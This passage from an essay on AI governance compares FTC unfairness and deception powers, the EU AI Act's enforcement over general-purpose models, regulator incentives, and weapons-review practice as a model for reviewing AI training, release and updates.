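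Regulators can study whole populations and act before every victim has sued. By statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The company's profit does not count as a benefit. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that it had then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any findings from these investigations. It could also proceed on the ground of deception, which would not require it to weigh benefits.

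Since August 2026 the European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not list benefits for the Commission to weigh against the risk, but EU institutions must act proportionately, so the Commission should not order a withdrawal if a safeguard would be enough. A companion app that one company builds on another's model might fall largely outside these powers, even if the app's own design causes the harm.

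Critics usually object that regulators are too cautious. An official who approves a harmful product may face a public inquiry, while one who delays a useful product seldom hears from the people it would have helped. Regulators also change position when governments change. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in his case (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025), but in February 2026 its chair asked the Justice Department whether the doctrine Mobley relies on was constitutional.

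An outside body is less exposed to these pressures, but it depends on others for access and enforcement. The ICRC could count wounds without an army's help, but it could not judge a weapon's military value on its own. Independent evaluators of AI have a similar problem when a developer sets the terms on which they examine its model. The AI Act partly solves this by giving a scientific panel of independent experts the right to send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The experts do not answer to the provider, and the Commission can investigate after receiving an alert.

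McClelland described some practical choices that any reviewing body faces. A committee brings together several kinds of expertise, but a senior committee meets rarely and may delay a project. A single reviewer is more flexible but may have too many cases. Some weapons reviewers have an effective veto, and others only advise. He thought managers should receive advice each time they decide whether to continue with a weapon, because otherwise they might not consider it properly. For an AI system, those decision points would include the start of training, release and any major update.

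He also held that an upgraded weapon counts as new, and needs another review, only if the upgrade affects what the weapon can do, so making it lighter to carry does not require one. This rule would need adjusting for chatbots. In the British trial, a warmer tone made people sadder when their conversations ended, even though it adds nothing to a model's capabilities. A provider that changes its companion's default manner should therefore have to weigh the effects again, even if the model is no more capable.
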